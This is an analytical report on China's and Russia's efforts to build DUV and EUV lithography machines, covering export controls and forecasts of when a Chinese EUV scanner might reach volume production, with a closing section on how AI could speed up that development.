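The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) developed the stepper with Planar, a Belarusian company experienced in lithography equipment. The official announcement, Technopolis Moscow's *The first Russian photolithograph with a resolution of 350 nanometers* (2025), reports that it uses a solid-state laser instead of the usual mercury lamp. The machine exposes a field 22 mm square on wafers up to 200 mm across, according to www1.ru's *First 350 Nanometer Photolithographer in Russia Developed in Zelenograd* (2025). That is 47 times the area of an earlier machine's field, which was 3.2 mm square.

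In September 2025 ZNTC signed its first supply contract, with a company in the Russian electronics group Element (www1.ru, 2025). By April 2026 ZNTC's chief executive had told an interviewer that sales had begun and that production of a 130 nm machine would start in 2027 (www1.ru, *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production*, 2026).

The stepper almost certainly exists. Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* reports that it passed official inspections and went into integration trials, but that it is unclear whether ZNTC can build it in volume. Its quality is harder to judge, because ZNTC's announcements give no overlay or throughput figures. heise online's *Chip production* says the developers disclose almost no details and compares the machine with Western technology of the 1990s. ASML's PAS 5500/275D, from that decade, printed 280 nm lines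 with an overlay of 40 nm.

ZNTC began working on chip-making equipment in 2021 and, with an experienced partner, took about four years to reach roughly the point the industry had reached 30 years earlier. It describes a "fully localized" 90 nm machine as a later goal, which suggests that the current stepper still depends on imported parts. The stepper could still be useful, because Russian chip makers had relied on foreign machines, including obsolete ASML models that reportedly came through China. heise online expects the new production lines to make microcontrollers and sensors.

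### SMEE's two decades

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) began work in 2002 under a state programme to build a Chinese scanner using 193 nm light. It fell well short of that goal, and the government started a second programme in 2008. The most detailed account of SMEE's record is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by AI Futures Project, a group that publishes technology forecasts.

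The only machines SMEE has sold steadily use 365 nm light from a mercury lamp. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts SMEE's share of the world market for these machines at 4 per cent. Customers mostly use SMEE's machines for packaging, which connects a finished chip to the circuit board and needs much coarser patterns than the chip itself. In 2025 SMEE moved its packaging-machine business into a new company, AMIES, so that SMEE could concentrate on machines for making chips.

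SMEE's 248 nm machine brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s but was then discontinued for lack of interest. Its 193 nm machine, the SSA600, is designed for the 90 nm generation of chips and existed as a prototype in 2011. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes the SSA600 as in mass production by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project finds negligible sales. Perhaps SMEE can build the machine but has few buyers.

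A government contract from December 2025 is probably the best guide to what SMEE can deliver. SMEE is to supply a 248 nm scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm for about $16 million. ASML announced a machine for the 100 nm generation in 2000. SMEE didn't have to compete for the contract, and the figures are specifications rather than test results.

Claims about SMEE's immersion scanner, the SSA800, have been much bolder. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. In November 2026 a Chinese news item, 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水：就算撤走DUV工程师，中国晶圆厂照样转* (2026), stated that the machine had passed acceptance tests in 2025 and entered mass production in 2026. The article gives no source, and no other report supports the claim. The writer may have confused the SSA800 with the machine described below,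 which SMEE engineers helped to build.

Besides its technical difficulties, SMEE had trouble getting chip makers to use its machines. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics rather than industrial engineers had checked the domestic machines, and that no chip maker had dared to switch one on in its factory. Factories had no reason to try one as long as they could buy from ASML. But a scanner improves mainly through use, because many of its faults show up only after thousands of wafers, so the lack of customers also kept SMEE from making its machines good enough to attract them.

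### Immersion scanners from Shanghai

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a company then about three years old. Yuliangsheng belongs to SiCarrier, an equipment maker that grew out of the electronics company Huawei.

Reports call Yuliangsheng's scanner a 28 nm machine, and Tom's Hardware writes that it prints features of that class in a single exposure. It can't print 28 nm lines that way. With an NA of 1.35 and the lowest possible k1, 193 nm light resolves

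0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

"28 nm" names a chip generation whose finest lines are wider than 28 nm. In principle, the same scanner could make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips, but it uses ASML scanners, so a Chinese 7 nm chip is not evidence of a Chinese lithography machine.

The Financial Times compared the design of Yuliangsheng's scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, which went on sale in about 2008. Neither Yuliangsheng nor SMIC has published any figures, so it is unknown whether the scanner comes close to that machine's overlay or throughput.

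In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. The next day the Reuters article *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, by Potkin, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), roughly a fifth of ASML's annual spending on research and development. Aishengna has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

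China's plan is to build about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025 (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*), so the plan equals about 4 per cent of that number in 2026 and 15 per cent in 2027. Many critical components still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays at suppliers. Building 20 scanners would require more imported components or Chinese replacements that don't exist yet.

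The customers are the contract manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The Information expected deliveries to them during 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. If so, the factories would use them for tests at first. Potkin's source called the production "mass" but expected more testing and considered the machine far from matching ASML's.

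These reports are fairly credible. Two news organisations had separate sources, and company records confirm Aishengna's capital and owners and show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. But only one unnamed person connects Aishengna to the scanners, and nobody has shown a scanner in public. JPMorgan analysts pointed out that a handful of machines provides little evidence about yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers.

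### The Shenzhen prototype

The most ambitious attempt is a complete EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Potkin revealed it in December 2025 in *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, relying mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. A team of former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025. It produces EUV light but had not made any working chips when the article appeared. The article's wording leaves open whether it had printed a test pattern.

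The government runs the project, which involves thousands of engineers, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes working on it. Many of the former ASML employees are Chinese-born and recently retired. They work under false names, and one was surprised when his signing bonus came with an identity card in an invented name. The two sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without these former employees.

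About 100 recent graduates take apart components from DUV and EUV machines and put them back together. A camera over each desk records the work, and anyone who reassembles a component successfully gets a bonus. The recordings presumably preserve the order of the steps, which isn't visible in a finished part.

Some of the prototype's parts come from older ASML machines. Others come from ASML's suppliers through second-hand dealers, and intermediary companies sometimes hid the buyer. The prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it knew nothing of this, and Nikon declined to comment.

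The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor. The team first tried to match the size of ASML's machine but failed, so it built one many times larger to get more power. Size matters little in a laboratory, but a larger machine may be harder to make accurate because it usually has longer light paths and more structure to keep still.

The optics are the prototype's weakest part. An institute in Changchun found a way to bring the light into the optical system, but the system still needs a lot of work. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* also identifies the mirrors as the main obstacle. A salvaged mirror would be only a temporary solution, because the next machine would need another complete set.

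The supporting evidence makes the project plausible but doesn't show how well the prototype works. Other people confirmed some details to Reuters, including the false identities and the Japanese components. Public documents support parts of the background. Government policies offered experts from abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, who once led light-source technology at ASML, now has a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. An auction site in China was selling old ASML equipment as recently as October 2025.

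Another suspicion is that China has a complete ASML machine. In June 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised this with ASML's executives. ASML denied it and supplied a list of its EUV machines. According to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (快科技, 2026), 314 are running, 26 have been retired, and none is in mainland China.

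ASML has an obvious interest in that answer, but it is also in a good position to know. EUV machines need regular servicing by its engineers, who would find it hard to overlook a missing one. Still, the list can't account for every spare part, and the reported salvage of components doesn't require a whole EUV machine.

The official target is for the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In July 2026, Reuters still described it as years from production.

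### Fifteen watts of light

Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 with roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed an EUV light source in Shanghai in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the source produces more than 15 W and that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese. The company expects to need another three to five years to commercialise it. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) lists output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

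What could a scanner do with 15 W? In ASML's machines, 200 W from the source becomes about 0.55 W at the wafer, so 15 W would become about 0.041 W. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a full field of 26 by 33 mm needs 0.257 joules. Each exposure would take

0.257 J / 0.041 W ≈ 6 seconds

A wafer with almost 100 fields would take about ten minutes, which is about six wafers an hour. ASML's NXE:3800E is rated at over 220 wafers an hour at the same dose.

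This assumes the 15 W is the power of the light that would enter the scanner. If Langdao measured it at the plasma, losses like those in ASML's source would leave about 3 W, and a wafer would take most of an hour.

EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) quotes a product page that lists a 1,000 W laser and more than 100 hours of continuous running, though the model on the page may not be the one displayed. The page's figures imply that 1.5 per cent of the laser's power becomes EUV light. Even at ASML's 5 per cent, this laser would yield only 50 W before losses, so Langdao would need a much more powerful laser as well as a more efficient process to supply a scanner. The page describes the source as low-power, and it may suit other uses such as inspection equipment, which can work with much less light.

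Other Chinese groups report better figures on individual measures. According to Tom's Hardware, Lin Nan's team has converted 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 W with an electrical discharge. An efficiency measured in a short experiment doesn't show that a source can run for weeks, and the 100 W may not be comparable with ASML's figures.

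Gigaphoton, an established Japanese maker of lithography lasers, built a powerful EUV light source, but it didn't lead to a Japanese EUV scanner. The company's source reached a maximum of 20 W in February 2013, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV light source from Gigaphoton reaches 20 Watt output* (2013). *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022) described short runs, driven by a carbon dioxide laser of more than 25 kW, at up to about 300 W, which was more than ASML's sources had when volume production began. No Japanese scanner followed because Nikon and Canon weren't building one for the market and ASML owned its source supplier.

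### Reasons for doubt

Chinese institutions have strong reasons to exaggerate their progress. CSIS says that local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's attention, and that announcing a breakthrough helps them get recognition and money. Some announcements also seem to be aimed at Washington. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests that China wants to show that restrictions are pointless and should end. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a Chinese 193 nm machine caused excitement years ago, but that he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

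Other claims have had even less evidence to support them. In March 2025, Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source ever confirmed this.

The incentive to boast explains Langdao's exhibition better than it explains the Shenzhen prototype, which the government tried to keep secret. The prototype is also described as crude and oversized, with second-hand parts, and as having made no working chips. Someone who wanted to impress Washington would probably have invented a better machine. The central claim is modest, since American laboratories were producing EUV light with a laser in 2000. It would be more surprising if a large, well-funded team with ASML veterans couldn't do the same.

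### From light to profitable production

Generating light, printing a pattern, making a working chip and producing chips in volume are separate achievements, though news reports often treat them as steady progress towards the same goal. Success at one is weak evidence that the next will follow.

Making the light requires a laser, a target and a vacuum, but not accurate mirrors or a precise stage. The light also doesn't have to be steady or last long.

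Printing a pattern requires optics good enough to form an image, but it can be done slowly. The first layer on a blank wafer also has no earlier layer to align with, and a researcher can choose the best of a hundred attempts.

Resolution alone can therefore be misleading. In 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced an electron-beam machine called Xizhi with a line width of 8 nm, matching the resolution of ASML's High-NA scanners. CSIS explains that Xizhi draws the pattern point by point, which suits research and mask making. A full field contains about 13 trillion squares 8 nm wide. If Xizhi drew a billion of these a second, it would need almost four hours to fill one field and about two weeks for a wafer.

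A working chip needs dozens of layers to line up and all the etching, coating and other steps between them to succeed. A new scanner's image also has to match those from the ASML machines in the same factory. A laboratory, however, can call the result a success if just one chip on the wafer works.

In volume production, almost every chip has to work and the machine has to keep running. If a weaker scanner spoiled an extra 1 per cent of the chips at each of the 34 lithography steps that a 7 nm chip needs with DUV light, the fraction left would be

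0.99³⁴ ≈ 0.71

so the factory would lose 29 per cent of its output. Speed and reliability multiply in the same way. A scanner that runs at half the speed and is available 60 per cent of the time instead of 90 does a third of the work, and the factory needs three of them, with three times the floor space and maintenance.

A company can accept such losses if the government pays for them or if the company has no other machine to buy, so China doesn't strictly need production to be profitable. But a factory with poor yields is a bad place to develop a scanner, because its engineers can't easily tell whether the scanner or another process step caused a defect.

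### What export controls prevent and what they encourage

Export controls make copying harder. China has never legally bought an EUV machine, so its engineers have had no complete one to study. But it imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count, and its engineers can take those apart. This may be one reason China's immersion DUV scanners are further along than its EUV machines, though immersion scanners are also much simpler.

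Rival builders also face controls on parts and other equipment. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else, and governments restrict many of the etching, coating and measuring machines that a factory would need to test an EUV scanner on the most advanced chips. The Japanese components that Aishengna uses could be restricted next. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China down for years.

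The controls also give Chinese machine makers customers with no better option, which SMEE never had. SMEE's 248 nm scanner failed when chip makers could freely buy ASML's scanners. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's scanner after losing access to many of ASML's best immersion machines. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Center, told Reuters that the controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography".

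Purchases of other equipment support this argument. Tom's Hardware, citing China's semiconductor industry association, reports that Chinese factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The share passed 40 per cent for etching and thin-film machines but was only 18 per cent for lithography, mostly machines for older chips and packaging, so having willing customers hasn't been enough. Since the end of 2025, the government has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers.

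That requirement makes it hard to say how much the export controls contributed. The controls can't have started the effort, because China set up SMEE long before they began. They probably affected the chip makers most, who now have a reason of their own to put up with unfinished machines.

The next test may be the MATCH Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in April 2026. It would ban selling immersion scanners to five Chinese companies, including SMIC and CXMT, and servicing the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt matching rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

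ASML argues that the law would backfire. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that it would speed up Chinese development (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, says ASML has held nearly 100 per cent of China's lithography market for almost 30 years, and that selling China machines more than a decade behind the best would preserve the gap. Both men have a financial interest in the argument, since about a fifth of ASML's revenue is at stake, but independent analysts have made a similar point. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports that they see no danger to ASML's dominance from the Chinese scanners unless the United States intervenes.

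The ban on servicing could hurt China sooner than the ban on sales, because its most advanced chips are all made on ASML machines already installed. But Fouquet told a forum in November that the machines would keep running without ASML's engineers, because other technicians would soon take over. Chinese factories already use outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML scanners running. Technicians who repair a scanner without the manufacturer's help also learn a good deal about how to build one, and they would keep that knowledge even if the United States later lifted the ban.

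## How long do forecasters expect a second EUV maker to need?

Most forecasters don't expect a Chinese EUV machine to be in large-scale chip production before the second half of the 2030s. The most detailed public forecast gives dates from 2037 to 2044. Several others give a date around 2030, but most of those dates are for a prototype that makes working chips or a machine that is offered for sale. ASML reached those points at least ten years before a customer used its machines to mass-produce 5 nm chips.

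The forecasts are all about China, because the prototype in Shenzhen is the most advanced known attempt to rival ASML's EUV machines.

### Dates derived from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project published its forecast in June 2026 together with The Substrate, another online publication. It estimates when two kinds of Chinese machines will reach large-scale commercial use: immersion machines for 7 nm chips and EUV machines for 5 nm chips. A prototype that produces light doesn't count, and neither do a few chips made under controlled conditions.

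The forecasters used two methods. In the industry method, they add the number of years the world's chip industry needed to get from first development to commercial use to the year China started. In the product method, they find the ASML machine most similar to China's best one and add the number of years ASML needed from there.

| Milestone and method | Years needed | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
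| Immersion, industry | 30, from Nikon's first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2002, when SMEE was founded | 2032 |
| Immersion, industry | 27, from ASML's first 248 nm machine (1991) to 2018 | 2011, SMEE's first 248 nm machine | 2038 |
| Immersion, product | 8, from ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
| Immersion, product | 11, from 2007 to 2018 | 2025 | 2036 |
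| EUV, industry | 23, from the founding of EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 2015, China's "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 23, as above | 2021, when Huawei took a central role | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 12, from ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 to 2020 | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, product | 14, from the demonstration machines of 2006 to 2020 | 2025 | 2039 |

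The forecasters take the middle of each range as their median, which gives about 2035 for immersion by either method, and 2041 or 2038 for EUV, depending on the method. They treat these dates as starting points to be adjusted for other evidence, but argue that anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

The dates depend heavily on the assumption that China will work at ASML's speed. The industry method for EUV is

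2020 − 1997 = 23 years

2015 + 23 = 2038, or 2021 + 23 = 2044

If China needed a third less time, the 23 years would shrink to 15.3 and the range would move almost eight years earlier, to between 2030 and 2036. The same cut would move the product method's range less, to 2033 or 2034, because it applies only to the years after 2025.

A date of 2030 is hard to reconcile with what China has built. A programme that started in 2015 and took 15.3 years would finish in 2030, and in 2025 it would have been 65 per cent complete, where ASML was in 2012. Chip makers had received ASML's pre-production machines by 2012, but the Shenzhen prototype had made no working chips by 2025. A programme that started in 2021 and took 15.3 years would have been where ASML was in 2003, and one that started in 2015 and moved at ASML's own pace would have been where ASML was in 2007. Both are plausible descriptions of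 the prototype. The first programme would finish in 2036 and the second in 2038, so the choice between them matters less than the wide range of dates suggests.

The same check casts doubt on 2032, the earliest date for immersion. That date counts from SMEE's founding, so China in 2026 should be where the industry was in 2012, when ASML had been selling the NXT:1950i for several years, but China has only just begun making immersion scanners. Counting from SMEE's first 248 nm machine puts China where the industry was in 2006, two years after ASML shipped its first immersion machine. That fits much better, and it moves the date to 2038.

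### The same word for different achievements

A month after the forecast appeared, news came that China was starting to produce immersion machines. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the forecast with machines due at three chip makers that same year. The forecast is about large-scale 7 nm production, however, and the forecasters already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming to mass-produce machines as early as 2027. Starting a year early would bring large-scale 7 nm production forward by only about a year, because chip makers would still need time to reach it after getting the machines. ASML's customers needed about nine years after the NXT:1950i to make 7 nm chips in volume.

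Forecasts for EUV differ even more in which milestone they predict. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project points out that ASML's EUV machines could have been called "pre-commercial" at any time from 2006 to 2019.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 37 people put the probability of a "yes" answer to *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023) at 85 per cent. A firm can market a machine long before chip makers use it for volume production. ASML was delivering EUV machines to chip makers nine years before they reached that stage.

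*Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), from the research organisation RAND's Forecasting Initiative, asked a stricter question. A machine must be able to expose at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030, and machines used only for research or demonstration do not count. The question sets no minimum for dose, overlay or yield. The crowd's final forecast was a 45 per cent probability that a Chinese organisation would produce such a machine in time.

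These forecasts can be compared by assuming that China follows ASML's path from the Shenzhen prototype. The product method puts that prototype 17 to 19 years behind ASML, so adding that gap to each of ASML's dates gives a rough schedule for China.

| What counts as success | ASML reached it | China at ASML's pace | What forecasters expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test chips from a demonstration machine | 2008 | 2025–2027 | Official target 2028; people close to the project say 2030 |
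| Pre-production machine at a chip maker | 2010 | 2027–2029 | Patel: by 2030; Metaculus: 85% before 2033 |
| Production machine at over 90 wafers an hour | 2017 | 2034–2036 | RAND Forecasting Initiative: 45% before 2030 |
| 5 nm chips in volume | 2020 | 2037–2039 | AI Futures Project: 2037–2044 |

The late-2030s forecast therefore conflicts with the RAND crowd's forecast, but not with Patel's or the Metaculus forecasters'. RAND's definition explains only about three years of the difference, and a 45 per cent chance before 2030 still means China would have a good chance of moving at least twice as fast as ASML did.

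People close to the Shenzhen project are more cautious than ASML's history would suggest. If the prototype makes its first working chips in 2030, China will have reached that stage about 22 years after ASML, and the same lag would put 5 nm production in 2042. The comparison is rough because a test chip may not be equivalent to a working chip, but it suggests that equating the prototype with ASML's machines of 2006 to 2008 overstated its progress. ASML's suppliers could also make more parts for those machines, while the Shenzhen team used salvaged ones.

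### Experts, crowds and patents

RAND also asked whether, before 2026, a Chinese organisation would produce immersion machines that could expose at least 140 wafers an hour. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd gave this a 37 per cent chance. No public evidence suggests that it happened. The crowd seems to have been somewhat too optimistic about China, though a single forecast is weak evidence of this.

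RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares the crowd with a panel that used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), both groups named similar factors, but the experts were slightly more accurate and put more weight on how little time China had. Only the immersion question had reached its deadline when the report came out in May 2026. When the answer to a single question is no, the group that gave the lower probability scores as more accurate, so this result is very little evidence about which method would do better on EUV.

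In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked seven industry experts when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. The wording is ambiguous because a country could sell competitive 248 nm machines without having any EUV machine, or make a subsidised EUV machine that no foreign company would buy. The survey is more useful for understanding what holds China back than for predicting a date. The experts rated people with technical know-how as China's most important missing input, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to equipment for inspection combined.

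In September 2026, analysts at the bank UBS used patents to judge how mature China's technology was. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that they think a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade, but expect high-volume production of immersion systems between about 2028 and 2031. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, they found China's light sources and laser subsystems about as mature as ASML's were 15 years before EUV mass production.

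UBS's immersion dates are earlier than those of the AI Futures Project, but again the two are forecasting different milestones. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and launched the NXT:1950i about five years later, and TSMC reached 7 nm production in 2018. If China in 2026 is where ASML was in 2004, then at ASML's pace it would have something like the NXT:1950i in about 2031 and large-scale 7 nm production only in 2040, later than either of the AI Futures ranges.

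Patents on light sources provide little information about mirrors, which are the weakest part of the Shenzhen prototype. Organisations also choose what to file, so a team that wants recognition may patent an idea that doesn't work well, and a secret project may patent nothing. UBS's method is still a useful check because it doesn't rely on the anonymous accounts behind most reports about Chinese machines.

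### "Fifteen years behind"

News reports often confuse how far behind a country is with how much longer it needs to reach mass production. UBS compares China in 2026 to ASML in 2004, a lag of 22 years. ASML reached mass production 15 years later, in 2019, so at the same pace China would reach it in 2041.

Jin (2026), in *Китай отстаёт от ASML на 15 лет*, reports that Zeiss puts China 15 years behind ASML. China would then begin volume production with EUV in about 2034 if it reaches that stage 15 years after ASML did, or in 2041 if it needs another 15 years from 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about 20 years, which would mean 2039 on the first reading.

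The best-known figure comes from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who told the Dutch newspaper NRC in 2024 that the export ban on EUV would make China lag 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. He was describing the lag in chip making, not the time needed to build an EUV machine. Regardless of EUV development in Shenzhen, that lag could shrink if Chinese chip makers use multipatterning on the machines they already have, or grow if they stop improving. The same article separately estimates that Huawei and its partners would need 10 to 15 years "at best", until 2034 to 2039, to develop EUV lithography and the technology around it.

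In The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, calls a one-off demonstration possible but high-volume manufacturing within the next decade unlikely.

### Would China work at ASML's pace?

The most serious weakness of the ASML-based method is that it relies on one case. The ranges reflect uncertainty about which years to count from, but not about how fast the work would go. The product method's range for EUV is two years wide, far narrower than the real uncertainty about such a project.

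The case is also a success, whereas Nikon's EUV machine never reached the market. One reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that the upper limit should be "never". The criticism is fair, because the method estimates only when China will succeed, assuming that it does. If there is a one-in-five chance that it never does, the date by which China is as likely as not to have succeeded is the 62.5th percentile of the published forecast (0.5 / 0.8), which is later than the published median.

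The starting year is also debatable. VerWey dates fundamental research on EUV from 1981 and applied research from 1993. Counting from 1993 would add four years to every date from the industry method, but 1997 is a reasonable choice because China can read the earlier research instead of repeating it. China's starting year is less clear. The Reuters report on the prototype, reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, describes the machine as the result of a six-year government initiative, which points to a start in 2019. That would give a date of 2042.

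Knowing what worked should save China time, but mostly in the early part of the 23 years, when developers tried most of the approaches they later abandoned, such as xenon and electrical discharges. Cymer was already promoting its tin source by 2007, and the last 12 or 14 years went mainly into making a known design powerful and reliable.

Espionage and hiring can help with that stage. The AI Futures Project reports that China has hacked ASML several times and that a former employee took secrets to China, though ASML said that case was probably not material to its business. Hiring experienced people may help more than stealing files. SMIC became a global competitor after hiring Liang Mong Song and other engineers who had worked at TSMC and Samsung. In 2021 CSET counted about 1,100 Chinese nationals at chip-equipment makers outside China. Few returned to China, but those who did often got top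 jobs.

The number of engineers might also matter. Another reader suggested that development speeds up with the square root of the workforce. By that rule, finishing in a third less time takes 2.25 times as many engineers, since (3/2)² = 2.25. China could probably afford them, but finding that many with relevant experience would be harder, and large teams spend more of their time coordinating.

Money is China's clearest advantage. The third phase of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, compared with the €6 billion that ASML spent on EUV. Lithography is one of the fund's targets, although much of the money will go to other equipment makers and to chip makers. Chinese suppliers also know that their government wants EUV machines, whereas ASML's suppliers had to judge whether EUV would ever be profitable. Chinese chip makers might need more than 100 EUV machines a year, compared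 with the tens that ASML sold in EUV's early years. But CSET judged in 2021 that China's equipment makers already had more subsidies available than they could use efficiently.

China has missed official targets for lithography machines before. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes the targets that China published in 2015. Domestic companies were to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, and China was to produce immersion scanners before 2025. China missed the 90 nm target almost completely. If the reports about Shanghai are right, it met the immersion target less than two years late, a smaller miss than is typical of EUV forecasts.

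China's suppliers are weaker than ASML's were. Zeiss and Trumpf were world leaders before EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research. The problem extends beyond the scanner. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of the photoresist that the country's chip makers use with 248 and 193 nm light, and they have barely begun work on resists for EUV.

Chinese chip makers also have less experience to offer. TSMC, Samsung and Intel helped ASML improve its machines by running them on the most advanced processes in the world. SMIC had revenue of $8 billion in 2024, compared with $122 billion for TSMC in 2025. SMIC also hasn't yet reached a viable yield at 5 nm, so its engineers would be testing an unfinished scanner on a process that they were still developing.

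The time a second EUV maker needs depends heavily on how much of the work can run in parallel. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the mask and the vacuum environment each took about ten years of research to be nearly ready for volume production. If China could develop them all at once, ten years might be enough. But engineers can't test how long a mirror lasts next to a powerful light source until they have one, so some of the work has to be done in sequence.

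A different light source might avoid some of these problems. A group at Tsinghua University is developing one based on a particle accelerator and has reportedly received money for a test site. A machine using it would still need mirrors, masks and stages. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a simple, easily scaled replacement for EUV is very unlikely to appear by 2030.

Money, hired engineers and a known goal are good reasons to expect China to need less than the 23 years ASML took, but weaker reasons to expect it to beat the 12 to 14 years that followed the first demonstration machines, when ASML also had excellent suppliers and customers. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how fast the work is going. According to an essay in American Affairs, which is more optimistic about Chinese toolmakers, China's chip industry association advised its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to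 foreigners. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends watching whether chip makers install domestic machines in their factories, and ignoring most announcements.

### Can AI shorten the work?

ASML developed EUV without the AI systems that engineers have now. The AI Futures Project calls the effect of these systems a large source of uncertainty in its forecast dates.

AI can help most immediately with software, because a newcomer has none of the code that ASML has built up over 30 years. The forecasters wrote in June that coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, could already help with the machine's own code, measurement software and computational lithography. In March, Patel said AI companies were moving towards selling an automated software engineer, and that models could already work on a task for hours.

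Faster programming won't bring the date forward if something else is delaying the machine. ASML's light source lacked power for years, and better control code could not have fixed that. Some of the code also depends on the hardware. An agent can write a controller for a wafer stage in an afternoon, but engineers then have to measure how the real stage bends and vibrates.

Simulation might save more time, because it applies to the parts that caused the delays. AI that could model the plasma well enough to suggest better shapes for the tin and the laser pulse would spare engineers many experiments. It could also choose the most informative experiments to do next and, in an automated laboratory, run some of them overnight.

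Physical work limits how much time AI can save. If a new supplier's mirrors need five rounds of polishing and measuring at six months each, they will take two and a half years. AI can't make the polishing much faster, but it would save a year if it cut the number of rounds to three. Durability testing is also slow, since running critical parts for the early target of 30,000 hours takes 3.4 years without a break. Engineers can test several parts at once and run them under harsher conditions, but some faults appear only with time. Trial production is slow too, because a wafer takes months to pass through a factory.

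A simple formula shows how much depends on the share of work that AI can speed up. If development would otherwise take 12 years from 2025, and AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the new time is

12 × (1 − f + f / s)

| Share of work AI speeds up | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.6 years, to about 2035 | 8.8 years, to about 2034 |
| 60% | 7.2 years, to about 2032 | 5.5 years, to about 2031 |

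Doubling the share of the work that AI speeds up helps much more than tripling the speed. Nobody has measured this share for lithography, and the formula assumes that tasks happen one after another. If AI speeds up only tasks that run alongside a slower task such as polishing, it saves no time.

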